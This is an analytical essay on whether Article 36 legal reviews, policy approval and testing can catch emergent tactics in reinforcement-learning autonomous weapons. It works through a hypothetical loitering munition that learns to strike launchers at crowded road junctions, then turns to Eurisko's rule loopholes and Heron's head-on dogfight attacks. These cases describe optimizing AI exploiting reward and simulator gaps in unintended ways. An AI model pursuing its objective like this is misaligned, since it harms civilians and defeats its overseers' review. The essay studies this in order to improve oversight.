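# Can weapons reviews detect emergent engagement strategies before fielding?

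## What is an emergent engagement strategy, and which checks come before fielding?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including systems that intercept incoming missiles and missiles that home in on enemy radar emissions. Engineers wrote the rules those older weapons use to choose a target and decide when to strike. Developers can now leave part of that work to an optimization program, which tries many courses of action in a simulator and keeps the ones that score well. The result may be a tactic that nobody on the design team specified or expected.

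Before a state fields a weapon (issues it to its forces for operational use), lawyers, officials and test engineers examine it. They developed their methods largely on weapons whose behaviour followed from a written design. It is an open question how well those methods work on a weapon whose tactics came from training.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States. It includes weapons that an operator can override, so long as they can strike without the operator's input. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and say it is shared by states, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They consider it too broad because it covers landmines and, on a loose reading,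 even a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and sends them propaganda. Their own base definition keeps the main idea but requires the weapon to be machine-based, which excludes dogs and soldiers. It also covers weapons that happen to be broken.

Governments have come close to a shared wording. The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed on a characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The characterization is not treaty law. The conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

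Some scholars want the definition to include learning or adaptation. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, for instance, define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and may also change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that this settles the argument in advance, since a weapon that goes on learning in the field almost certainly cannot pass the testing that the law requires. The objection is a little unfair, because changing the rules is optional in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. But there is still a good reason to leave learning out of the definition here, which is that an emergent strategy does not depend on learning in the field. Training can produce the strategy in the laboratory, and engineers can then freeze the software so that every copy of the weapon carries the same tactic.

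An emergent engagement strategy sits in the software, whatever airframe carries it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and times the strike is itself a weapon system. The software is a sensible place for a reviewer to look.

### How training produces a tactic

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. Engineers supply a policy, a simulator and a reward. The policy is the rule that turns the weapon's sensor readings into an action. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The simulator is a program that computes what would happen in the world after a given action in a given situation. The reward is a number that engineers assign to outcomes they want to encourage or discourage.

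Training runs as a loop. The simulator sets up a situation, say a missile launcher on a road with four armed drones overhead. The policy picks an action, the simulator computes the consequence, and the program books the reward, positive or negative. This goes on until the simulated mission ends and the program adds up the total. An algorithm then nudges the weights, so that choices which came before high totals become more likely and choices which came before low totals become less so. Then the next mission starts. There may be millions of them, and along the way the policy tries some actions more or less at random, which is how it comes upon options that no engineer suggested. Written out, training looks for weights θ that make this quantity large:

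J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last step, and E is the average over all the missions the simulator generates while a policy with weights θ makes the choices.

The reward formula does not specify tactics. Engineers define what counts as success and what the simulated world contains, and the search accepts any tactics that earn a high total reward there. These can include tactics a human officer would refuse to use, if what the officer objects to does not reduce the reward or is not modeled in the simulator.

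### The road junction

In a hypothetical case, a force develops a group of loitering munitions to destroy mobile missile launchers. These munitions are small aircraft with warheads that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it. Training rewards the group for every launcher destroyed and penalizes it for every munition lost. The trained group follows a strategy that nobody asked for. It attacks a launcher on sight while it has munitions to spare. When few remain, it shadows the launcher and holds fire until the launcher slows at a road junction, where a hit is most likely.

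The strategy can follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose destroying a launcher earns 10 points and using up a munition loses 1 point. A dive hits a moving launcher with probability 0.4 and one slowing at a junction with probability 0.9. A launcher under watch has a 0.8 chance of reaching a junction before it disappears under cover, in which case the remaining munitions fly home. With one munition left, attacking now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 points on average, and waiting is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 − 1) = 6.4. With more munitions in the air, a miss matters less because another can follow. Attacking now with n munitions left is worth 3 + 0.6 × V(n − 1), where V(n − 1) is the value of the better choice with one munition fewer.

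| Munitions left | Attack now (average points) | Wait for the junction (average points) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | Wait |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.0 | Wait |
| 3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | Attack |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.1 | Attack |

The best policy therefore attacks at once with three or more munitions left and waits with one or two. This threshold isn't written in the code. It follows from five numbers and is sensitive to them. If the chance of reaching a junction falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the group also attacks at once with two munitions left and waits only with the last one. Real systems are sensitive in the same way on a far larger scale. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour in significant ways that are often hard to make sense of.

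The simulator contains launchers, roads and munitions but no civilian traffic, so in training only launchers slow down at junctions, and every strike hits a valid target and raises the score. Real junctions are crowded with buses and cars, which slow down there for the same reason the launchers do.

A penalty for civilian harm would not have prevented this on its own, because the penalty never applies in a simulator without civilians. It could have done so if the simulator had also included traffic. With the numbers above, and assuming the open road is empty, an expected penalty of more than 4.25 points for each strike at a junction would shift the last munition's attack to the open road.

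Restricting what the munitions may hit does not help either. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships, because these carry a much lower risk of turning out to be civilian objects at the moment of the strike. This is a good safeguard against mistaken targets, but a missile launcher is a military objective whether it is at a junction or in a forest, and the harm in the example falls on the people around it. The rule of proportionality covers them by forbidding an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Not every strike at a junction would break that rule, and at three in the morning the tactic might well be safer than a chase through a village. But the policy does not distinguish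 strikes that would break the rule from those that would not, and nobody knows that it is waiting for junctions.

### Why this is not a malfunction

An emergent engagement strategy is a way of choosing, timing or approaching targets that a weapon's software arrived at by optimizing and that its designers neither specified nor expected. Waiting for the junction is an example. Such a strategy differs from common weapon problems, in which the weapon departs from its design or someone deceives it, and engineers know roughly what to look for. Mistaking a school bus for a launcher is a sensor error, and releasing a munition two seconds early because of a coding slip is a software fault. Transmitting false navigation signals or parking a wooden launcher in a field is enemy interference.

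The munitions at the junction work as built. The sensors identify the launcher correctly, the code runs as written, there is no jamming, and the policy earns the reward it was trained to maximize. The unexpected part is how it earns that reward, so ordinary repairs don't fix the problem and may make it worse. A better camera, for example, would let the munitions time their dive more exactly.

The official definition of a failure does not fit this case well. The Department of Defense directive defines it as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended, with causes that range from coding errors to jamming and decoys. In the example, the designers intended the munitions to destroy launchers, and they did. "As intended" could be stretched to cover an unspoken wish that the munitions keep away from crowds, but an engineer cannot test against a wish that nobody has written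 down. The consequences are easier to classify, because the directive counts unacceptable collateral damage as an "unintended engagement", which would cover a strike on a valid target with too many people near it. The directive also requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", so its drafters apparently did not think that looking for faults was enough.

An emergent strategy is not bad in itself. Training software this way is attractive partly because it may find better tactics than people do, and a commander might welcome some of them. But a reviewer has to know that a tactic exists before anyone can judge it.

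### Three checks before fielding

The word "review" covers several distinct processes. Wood and Hamilton separate three of them in American practice, and each answers a different question.

Legal review determines whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to carry out this review. The United States has not joined, but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. For policy approval, officials decide whether the weapon meets the defence ministry's own rules. In the United States, senior officials make this decision for many autonomous weapons under the directive already quoted, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update. In test and evaluation, engineers use simulations and live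 trials to find out what the weapon does and where it fails.

Other countries may divide the work differently. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN negotiations, lists legal review and testing as separate steps and includes no equivalent of the American senior approval.

The loitering munitions could pass all three checks, each done competently, and still reach the troops with the junction tactic in their policy. In this scenario, the engineers run several hundred missions in the simulator used to train the policy, and report a high hit rate and no strikes on anything but launchers. The officials check whether the munitions stay within the area and time that a commander sets, and the records show that they do. The lawyer asks whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, and finds excellent evidence that they can.

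All three processes missed it because they draw on the same underlying evidence, which, as Wood and Hamilton note, makes them a weaker barrier than their number suggests. Suppose that each check alone overlooked a given tactic one time in five. If the checks were independent, all three would overlook it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, fewer than one in a hundred. If all three depend on one set of tests, and the tactic does not show in those tests, the figure stays near one in five. In practice it should fall between the two, because a lawyer or an official can ask a question that sends the engineers back to work. It would have helped to ask where the strikes take place, or what the weapon does when it is running out of munitions, but a report full of clean hits gives reviewers little reason to think of such questions.

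The case raises two separate questions. The first is whether legal review, policy approval and testing can reveal a tactic like this one before the weapon reaches the troops. The second is whether a state is negligent if it fields the weapon without testing that could have revealed the tactic. Negligence here means failing to take reasonable care against a risk that the state knew of or should have known of. The charge is weak if no feasible test would have shown the munitions waiting at the junction, and much stronger if an afternoon of simulated traffic would have shown it.

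## What must a legal review under Article 36 foresee?

The lawyer in the road-junction case approved the munitions because forces could direct them at a specific military objective. Whether that was enough depends on how much Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a reviewer to foresee. The article is a single sentence, and the states that drafted it left its main terms undefined.

### The duty and its parts

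A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". When governments drafted the protocol, some wanted an international body to judge new weapons, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The idea got little support, so each state judges its own weapons.

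According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006), a state that builds a weapon should review it at the design stage, again while engineers develop and test prototypes, and in any case before signing a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review before the purchase and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another government's. Timing matters more for a trained weapon than for a rifle. A lawyer who joins at the design stage can ask what the simulator will contain, and might notice that it has no civilian traffic, rather than receiving a finished policy and a test report at the end.

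The terms "weapon", "means" and "method" overlap. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) treats a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that proposes targets to human analysts. A method is the way forces use a weapon or a means.

The words "some or all circumstances" make the review more than a yes-or-no decision, because many weapons are unlawful only in some circumstances. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could approve for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. The reviewer therefore has to know something about where and in what situations the weapon will operate, and what it will do there.

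### Who has to review, and who does

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, which obliges them to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but review new weapons as a matter of policy. The American government has told other states that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that its weapons are lawful but, as Buchan notes, does not call them a customary obligation.

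Both governments choose their words carefully because customary law can bind states that never signed the treaty. Such law forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Those who argue that Article 36 has become custom point to the protocol's wide membership and to an earlier review obligation in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Buchan objects that most parties to the protocol probably do not carry out reviews, and that the two non-parties known to do so do not accept that they have to. Those two states' conduct carries special weight because no treaty compels it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, reports that scholars remain divided but finds some evidence for a narrower customary duty.

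A duty to review weapons can also rest on grounds other than Article 36. The ICRC reasons that because states may not use unlawful weapons, they must find out which of their weapons are unlawful. Buchan, like Goussac and Liivoja in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), relies on Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to ensure respect for international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. That duty would bind the United States and Israel too. But Buchan considers it narrower than Article 36 because it requires review only before fielding and only under international humanitarian law.

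Far fewer states review weapons than have promised to. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. SIPRI (2017) still knew of only "a very limited number" with a formal mechanism. Buchan (2026) gives a figure of fewer than 20 countries, about one for every nine parties to the protocol, but it comes from a 2019 article and may be out of date. It may also be too low, since governments usually keep reviews secret and some may conduct them without saying so. A few governments have become more open. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts described how their countries review autonomous weapons.

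By these figures, most countries conduct no legal reviews of weapons, so an emergent engagement strategy would go unreviewed there. The rest of this section covers the states that do conduct them.

### "Normal or expected" use

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, which its 2006 guide quotes, limits the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use". A state need not "foresee or analyse all possible misuses", because almost any weapon can be misused. Boulanin describes this limit as generally accepted. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) applies the same limit to autonomous weapons. Reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use.

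The limit makes sense for a rifle, because a soldier can fire any rifle at a civilian. If that possibility counted against the weapon, every rifle would fail review.

A literal reading of "expected use" causes trouble with the loitering munitions. Their designers expected them to attack launchers on sight, so waiting for a junction would not be part of their expected use, and the lawyer could ignore it. Every emergent engagement strategy would by definition fall outside the review, and a developer who knew less about its own weapon would leave the lawyer less to examine. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted that.

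The commentary's exception for misuse is better read as covering only what people do with a weapon, since people are the ones who use it. A commander who sends four munitions after a missile launcher is using them exactly as the manual describes. The strikes at the junction result from this normal use, so the exception does not cover them. The ICRC's guide supports this reading, since it includes a weapon's "foreseeable effects" among the things reviewers should consider, along with its characteristics and expected use.

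That moves the argument from what the designers expected to what a reviewer could have foreseen. This standard is more demanding because a reviewer can be at fault for missing something foreseeable that nobody foresaw. Vestner and Borgesano take a similar view. They accept that states need not foresee all misuses. But they hold that states must apply higher diligence to systems that learn, because what such systems learn may be unpredictable, though they do not specify how much higher.

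Much also depends on how specifically we describe what must be foreseen. Anyone who understands reinforcement learning can foresee that a trained weapon may time its attacks in a way nobody specified, but few people would guess without tests that this particular weapon waits for junctions when it is down to its last two munitions. It is fair to expect a reviewer to know the general risk and to ask for tests for it. Whether the reviewer should also have foreseen the junction tactic depends on what those tests would have shown.

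### Predictable enough to review

The ICRC argues in the 2025 position paper that if reviewers have to anticipate how a weapon will operate, the weapon "must be understandable, predictable and explainable". When a design prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining what the weapon does, using it amounts to blind firing. The ICRC would class such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature, and the law prohibits weapons of that kind.

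The paper applies this to swarms that may show emergent behaviour. Engineers can describe such a swarm's performance only in probabilities, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that such swarms, when based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

This would be a strong safeguard if reviewers could tell which weapons they didn't understand. But the munitions look predictable. Engineers can closely forecast how many launchers a group will destroy and can add that the group has never dived on anything else, so a lawyer with those forecasts has no particular reason to suspect a gap in their understanding.

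A weapon can behave probabilistically and still be lawful to use. Artillery shells scatter, but forces use artillery lawfully because gunners have measured the scatter and know how far from the target a shell may land. For the munitions, the engineers measured only how often a dive hits. Their forecast of the hit rate may be accurate, but the risk to civilians depends on where along the road the dives take place, which the engineers never measured.

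Demanding an explanation is more useful. If the lawyer had asked why the group sometimes follows a launcher for several minutes without attacking, the engineers would have had to investigate and might have found the tactic within a day. But someone must first notice the delay and think it worth asking about.

A review could also require too much. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a given output, so a strict requirement to do so would exclude most weapons that depend on one. The ICRC recommends a less strict standard, a treaty ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Reviewers would need to know how much is sufficient, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires of a weapon's design.

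### Attaching conditions

A reviewer who has doubts about a weapon can still approve it with conditions. The 2006 guide allows approval on condition that the armed forces write restrictions into the weapon's operating procedures or rules of engagement. Australia's guidance lets a reviewer find a weapon generally lawful, subject to stated considerations about its use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it can make the distinction accurately.

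That remedy requires the reviewer to know where the weapon performs badly, as the tests had shown in Buchan's example. Only a reviewer who knew about the junction tactic would think to write a similar condition, such as barring crews from launching the munitions near busy junctions in daytime.

Broad conditions on a weapon's use can work even when the reviewer does not know which behaviour they need to guard against. The ICRC wants states to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it strikes, and to use it only where no civilians are present. If there were no civilians in the area, the junction tactic would not directly harm any, even if no one had discovered it. Buchan lists similar options for reviewers whose technical experts cannot reassure them: restricting the weapon to defence, confining it to stable and predictable environments,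 or keeping it under direct human control throughout.

But mobile launchers travel on the same roads as civilians, so a condition that confined the munitions to empty country would take away much of their purpose. If an officer had to approve each dive, they would no longer be autonomous weapons. A defence ministry that has paid for autonomy will press the reviewer for a narrower condition, which is safe only if the reviewer knows what the weapon does.

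### Reviewing the targeting

Lawyers have traditionally reviewed weapons mainly under weapons law, which covers the weapon itself, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. Targeting law governs particular attacks. It requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, take feasible precautions and follow the rule of proportionality. Commanders apply these rules in the field because whether an attack complies depends on who is near the target at the time.

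In an autonomous weapon, software makes some of the decisions a commander used to make. Boulanin therefore proposed in 2015 that reviewers of such weapons also consider whether the system can comply with the targeting rules. Natalia Jevglevskaja's *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2021) likewise treats targeting law as part of the review for systems that learn. Damian Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Department of Defence, has developed the idea furthest. His *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that the traditional review is insufficient and that reviewers should apply both weapons law and the targeting rules that apply to the weapon's autonomous functions. His *A Functional Approach*, published by the Lieber Institute, suggests adding a "functional review" step directed at the software.

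This is the most promising of the replies, because the reviewer does not have to guess the tactic. Under weapons law, the lawyer asks whether the munitions can hit a launcher and nothing else, and they can. Under the rule of proportionality, the lawyer has to ask how many civilians are likely to be near the launcher when the munitions hit it. The test report would show zero in every mission, because the simulator contained no civilians. A careless reader would take the zero as good news, but a careful one would ask how a weapon that searches along roads never came near a civilian, and would discover the reason.

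Nobody can judge the proportionality of a single strike in advance, because the value of destroying a launcher changes with the military situation. But a reviewer can find out whether a weapon tends to choose places and times that increase the harm, and tell the people who will use it. Commanders need this information because, according to the ICRC, they must be satisfied before activating an autonomous weapon that every strike it could make would be lawful. A commander who doesn't know about the junction tactic cannot make that judgement properly.

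Buchan's discussion of an Israeli system called Where's Daddy? shows how such a finding would help. Once the military has marked people as targets, the software tracks them to their homes, where an attack is more likely to succeed. Human operators then decide whether and when to strike. Buchan thinks this tracking creates a clear risk to civilians, and that a reviewer should warn commanders of it and require a careful estimate of the harm before each attack. The munitions do something similar when they wait for a junction. But the Israeli military knew what its software was for, so a reviewer could have read about the risk in the system's description.

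Reviewing the targeting also has a weakness, because the result depends on which situations are tested. If the engineers responded to the lawyer by adding pedestrians to the villages but left the roads empty, the new report would look reassuring even though the tactic remained.

### Is a learned tactic a method of warfare?

Article 36 covers methods as well as weapons, but Buchan and the ICRC's guide differ on whether methods include tactics. Buchan, following a 2017 paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland, defines a method as the "structural" use of a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones. This definition excludes the specific tactics, techniques and procedures that members of the armed forces use on the battlefield. The ICRC's guide includes the ways in which forces are to use a weapon under their doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement.

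Waiting for a junction is a clearly structural use of the munitions, because every copy carries the same policy and will hold fire in the same way whenever it meets the same conditions. A drone pilot who decided to wait on a particular day would be making a battlefield choice, which no lawyer would have had to review in advance. The ICRC's wider list does not settle the matter, because it concerns tactics that a force has adopted, and no force adopted this one.

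A simpler way to bring the tactic into the review is to treat the policy that produces it as part of the weapon. States commonly treat a weapon as including any system that forms an "integral element" of it. The Netherlands and Switzerland apply this to a missile's targeting sensor, and Buchan regards the whole of Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a target to engaging it. The policy that determines when a munition dives is at least as integral as a sensor, so the reviewer has to examine the resulting tactic as a characteristic of the weapon, like its range.

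This matters particularly in the United States, where, according to Buchan, lawyers review weapons and weapon systems but not methods in general. American reviewers must therefore examine the junction tactic if it is part of the weapon, but could leave it out if it were only a method.

### What the reviewer gets to see

A lawyer reviewing a weapon mostly reads documents and does not usually watch the weapon being tested. The ICRC's guide lists what the file should contain, starting with a full technical description and the types of target the weapon is meant for. The reviewer also needs to know how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon covers, and whether its foreseeable effects can be confined to the target. The file should also include medical and environmental evidence.

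A reviewer who relied on accuracy figures would favour the trained policy's junction tactic over the behaviour its designers intended, which was to attack on sight every time. We can compare the two for a group of four munitions, using the numbers from the hypothetical case and assuming that attacks on sight happen on the open road and that a launcher that survives one stays in view.

| Result | Always attack on sight | Trained policy |
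|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 87% | 93% |
| Munitions used per mission (average) | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Dives that hit | 40% | 48% |
| Dives on anything but a launcher | 0 | 0 |
| Missions with a strike at a junction | 0% | 29% |

The trained policy is as good or better on every measure in the first four rows. It destroys more launchers with fewer munitions, and more of its dives hit, which should reassure a lawyer worried about stray warheads. The tactic is visible only in the last row, which shows that it occurs in more than a quarter of the missions. The engineers could calculate this figure by plotting the strikes in their existing records on a map, but the guide's list doesn't specifically call for such a map, so a reviewer would have to request it.

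The guide does recommend giving reviewers the power to request further information and order tests, but the usefulness of that power depends on who has the information. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private developers hold much of the data and expertise that a meaningful review needs, while the legal duty stays with the state. Companies may withhold information to protect trade secrets or because they fear liability. Classification can also restrict access, and reviewers may lack the technical knowledge to see what is missing.

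A manufacturer could hand over every document it has and still send a misleading file, because its engineers report what the customer asked them to measure. In the junction case, the lawyer would be reading about hit rates unless someone went back to the raw records.

### How much a review can be expected to catch

Buchan identifies four technical obstacles to reviewing weapons that use artificial intelligence, some more relevant to emergent strategies than others. The most familiar is that neural networks are "black boxes". A system may have an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, but without a technical explanation for that record, its compliance may be what Buchan calls "more luck than judgement". The munitions' clean record in the simulator fits this description well.

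Incomplete, synthetic or biased training data is another obstacle, because it can lead a system to act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A decade earlier, Boulanin made the related point that if the software's model of the world leaves out likely events, the weapon may respond to them in unexpected ways. The junction case is slightly different and perhaps worse, because the munitions do not respond to the traffic at all. They do what they did in training, which is dangerous because their model leaves out the traffic.

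Buchan links emergent behaviour to a further obstacle, machine learning that continues through a system's life. A weapon that keeps learning may need another review, but emergent behaviour can also occur without continued learning, as the junction tactic shows. Reviewers have a better chance of finding a tactic that is already fixed in the software, because it exists at the time of the review.

The remaining obstacle, interference by an adversary, is a serious problem for reviewers but a separate one.

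Buchan concludes that the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer should impose strict conditions or, if those would not be enough, refuse approval. Placing the burden on the experts is sensible because they, unlike the reviewer, can run new simulations. Under this approach, a report with no civilians in it would leave the question of civilian harm open, whereas the lawyer in the junction case treated it as a clean result.

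Goussac and Liivoja concluded more generally in July 2026 that legal reviews of military AI are "essential but insufficient". They are essential because the law requires them and because, with no international system of inspection, they are the main way for a state to show that its weapons can be used lawfully. They are insufficient partly for technical reasons. Reviewers have to foresee effects, but established testing methods do not transfer easily to software that is opaque and may fail when conditions differ from its training. Developers also keep updating such software, while a review ordinarily takes place at a fixed point. Since AI has so many military uses, reviewers may also have to apply a much wider range of law than they are used to.

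Their deeper objection is that a review only applies existing rules. A national reviewer cannot settle what the rules ought to be, including how much human involvement the law should require. Nor can a reviewer settle how much understanding the ICRC's "sufficiently" should require. Until states agree on how well they must understand a weapon before fielding it, each reviewer will have to decide when to stop asking questions. If the weapon hits its targets accurately, has no recorded strikes on civilians, and a ministry is waiting for it, a lawyer could reasonably stop there.

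## What unexpected tactics have optimizing systems found, and when were they noticed?

For more than forty years, programs that search for high scores have found tactics their makers did not expect, in war games, simulated dogfights and laboratory experiments. A lawyer who knows of these cases might ask more questions about a clean test report. For a weapons review, it matters whether somebody noticed the tactic during training, in a later test, or only after other people had to deal with the result.

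### Eurisko's fleets

In July 1981, players of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with hundreds of pages of rules, met in San Mateo, California, for a national tournament. Each entrant designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fought the other fleets. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, brought a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko. He had never played the game before, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

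Eurisko's objective was to win simulated battles. Lenat gave it a description of the rules and a sensible-looking fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko altered the design, threw out versions that broke the rules, and ran battles between the rest. It compared each winner with the loser, turned the differences into rules of thumb, such as "more armour is better", and used these to guide the next round of changes. It could not try every design, because a ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which makes about 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets. After some 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count, the program had settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons.

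Experienced players jeered at the fleet, but it won. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, describes a typical battle. An enemy with 20 ships sank about 15 of Lenat's in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. By the end of the fifth exchange, the enemy had no ships left and Lenat still had more than 40.

Eurisko found the oddest ship in the fleet by accident. In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy missed it round after round. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of the fleet, then looked for another ship that could destroy it, in case an opponent had the same idea. Under the 1981 rules, the tiny ship could hold the front line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would in effect start again. In the final, Lenat pointed this out to his opponent, who did a few calculations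 and surrendered.

Lenat knew what was in his fleet before he entered it in the tournament, because he let Eurisko run overnight, read its output every morning and removed rules he thought were wrong. He credited the win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program. The game's designers discovered the tactics only at the tournament. They knew the rules better than anyone, but their mathematical model of those rules had wrongly convinced them that the best fleet was about twenty huge ships. Reviewers in a weapons programme would be in the designers' position.

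The organisers responded by banning repairs, among other changes. Lenat ran the program again under the 1982 rules, and it produced almost the opposite fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armour. That fleet also won. The rule changes had blocked only the tactics the organisers had already seen.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were about the game's rules rather than war. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat called such finds loopholes unforeseen by the game's designers, and he doubted that many would apply to real navies. A weapon trained in a simulator could also learn such tactics, and a reviewer who found one would have to determine whether it applied outside the simulator.

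This history should be treated with some caution, because nearly every detail comes from Lenat, and later retellings contradict the 1983 paper on matters as basic as whether the ships had armour. The outline does have some outside support. Housman (1982), in the draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, notes that "contrary to many expectations" the tournaments were won by plain "Rocks" rather than wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers", and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. At least one other entrant came close to Eurisko's design. Lenat's opponent in the 1981 final brought heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but did not have the unhittable ship.

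### Head-on attacks at AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered software agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close-range, one-on-one combat, each trying to shoot the other down. An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other agents and then an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger. It beat Banger 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

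Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired its gun head-on and veered away at the last moment. Some of these passes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. When American pilots train against each other, they are normally not allowed to face off directly or come within 500 feet. The rule is meant to prevent accidents, but the tactic is also dangerous in real combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

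The contest's scoring helps to explain why the tactic paid. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it in their account of the agent that came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet, for d between 500 and 3,000, the damage per second was

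(3000 − d) / 2500

The rate is 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The formula doesn't depend on which way the opponent is facing, so a shot from the front scores as much as a shot from behind, where dogfighting pilots traditionally try to be. The head-on shot is much harder to make because two jets flying at 400 knots each approach one another at about 1,350 feet per second and cross the whole scoring band in less than two seconds. At the near end of the band, the cone is about 17 feet wide.

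A person can seldom hold that aim, but the agents had advantages no pilot has. The simulator gave them the exact position and speed of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, and accepted new control inputs 50 times a second. An aircraft lost only if gunfire destroyed it or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, so flying through wreckage carried no penalty. This simulator left out debris, much as the road-junction simulator left out traffic, and in each case the missing hazard is a main reason for a person to avoid the tactic.

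It is unclear whether the tactic was unexpected. Pilots have a rule against it, so people had already thought of it, although the Center for Public Integrity calls it "unimaginable for human pilots". GTRI, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which entered a rival agent, says more cautiously that facing the opponent and shooting is difficult and not something fighter pilots typically do. None of this shows that Heron's own engineers were surprised. The case counts as an emergent engagement strategy only if they were, so it is weaker evidence than Eurisko's lifeboat. It is still good evidence that an optimizing program may adopt a tactic that people know about and have agreed not to use.

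People noticed the tactic during the contest, which was itself a test. It appeared in fight after fight in front of a live audience, and Aviation Week's *DARPA* reported that the commentators called the agent "hyperaggressive". In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped to run the contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, name forward gun attacks as key to Heron's success. Banger, who had watched the earlier rounds, tried to evade the attack and survived the early passes of the last fight before losing.

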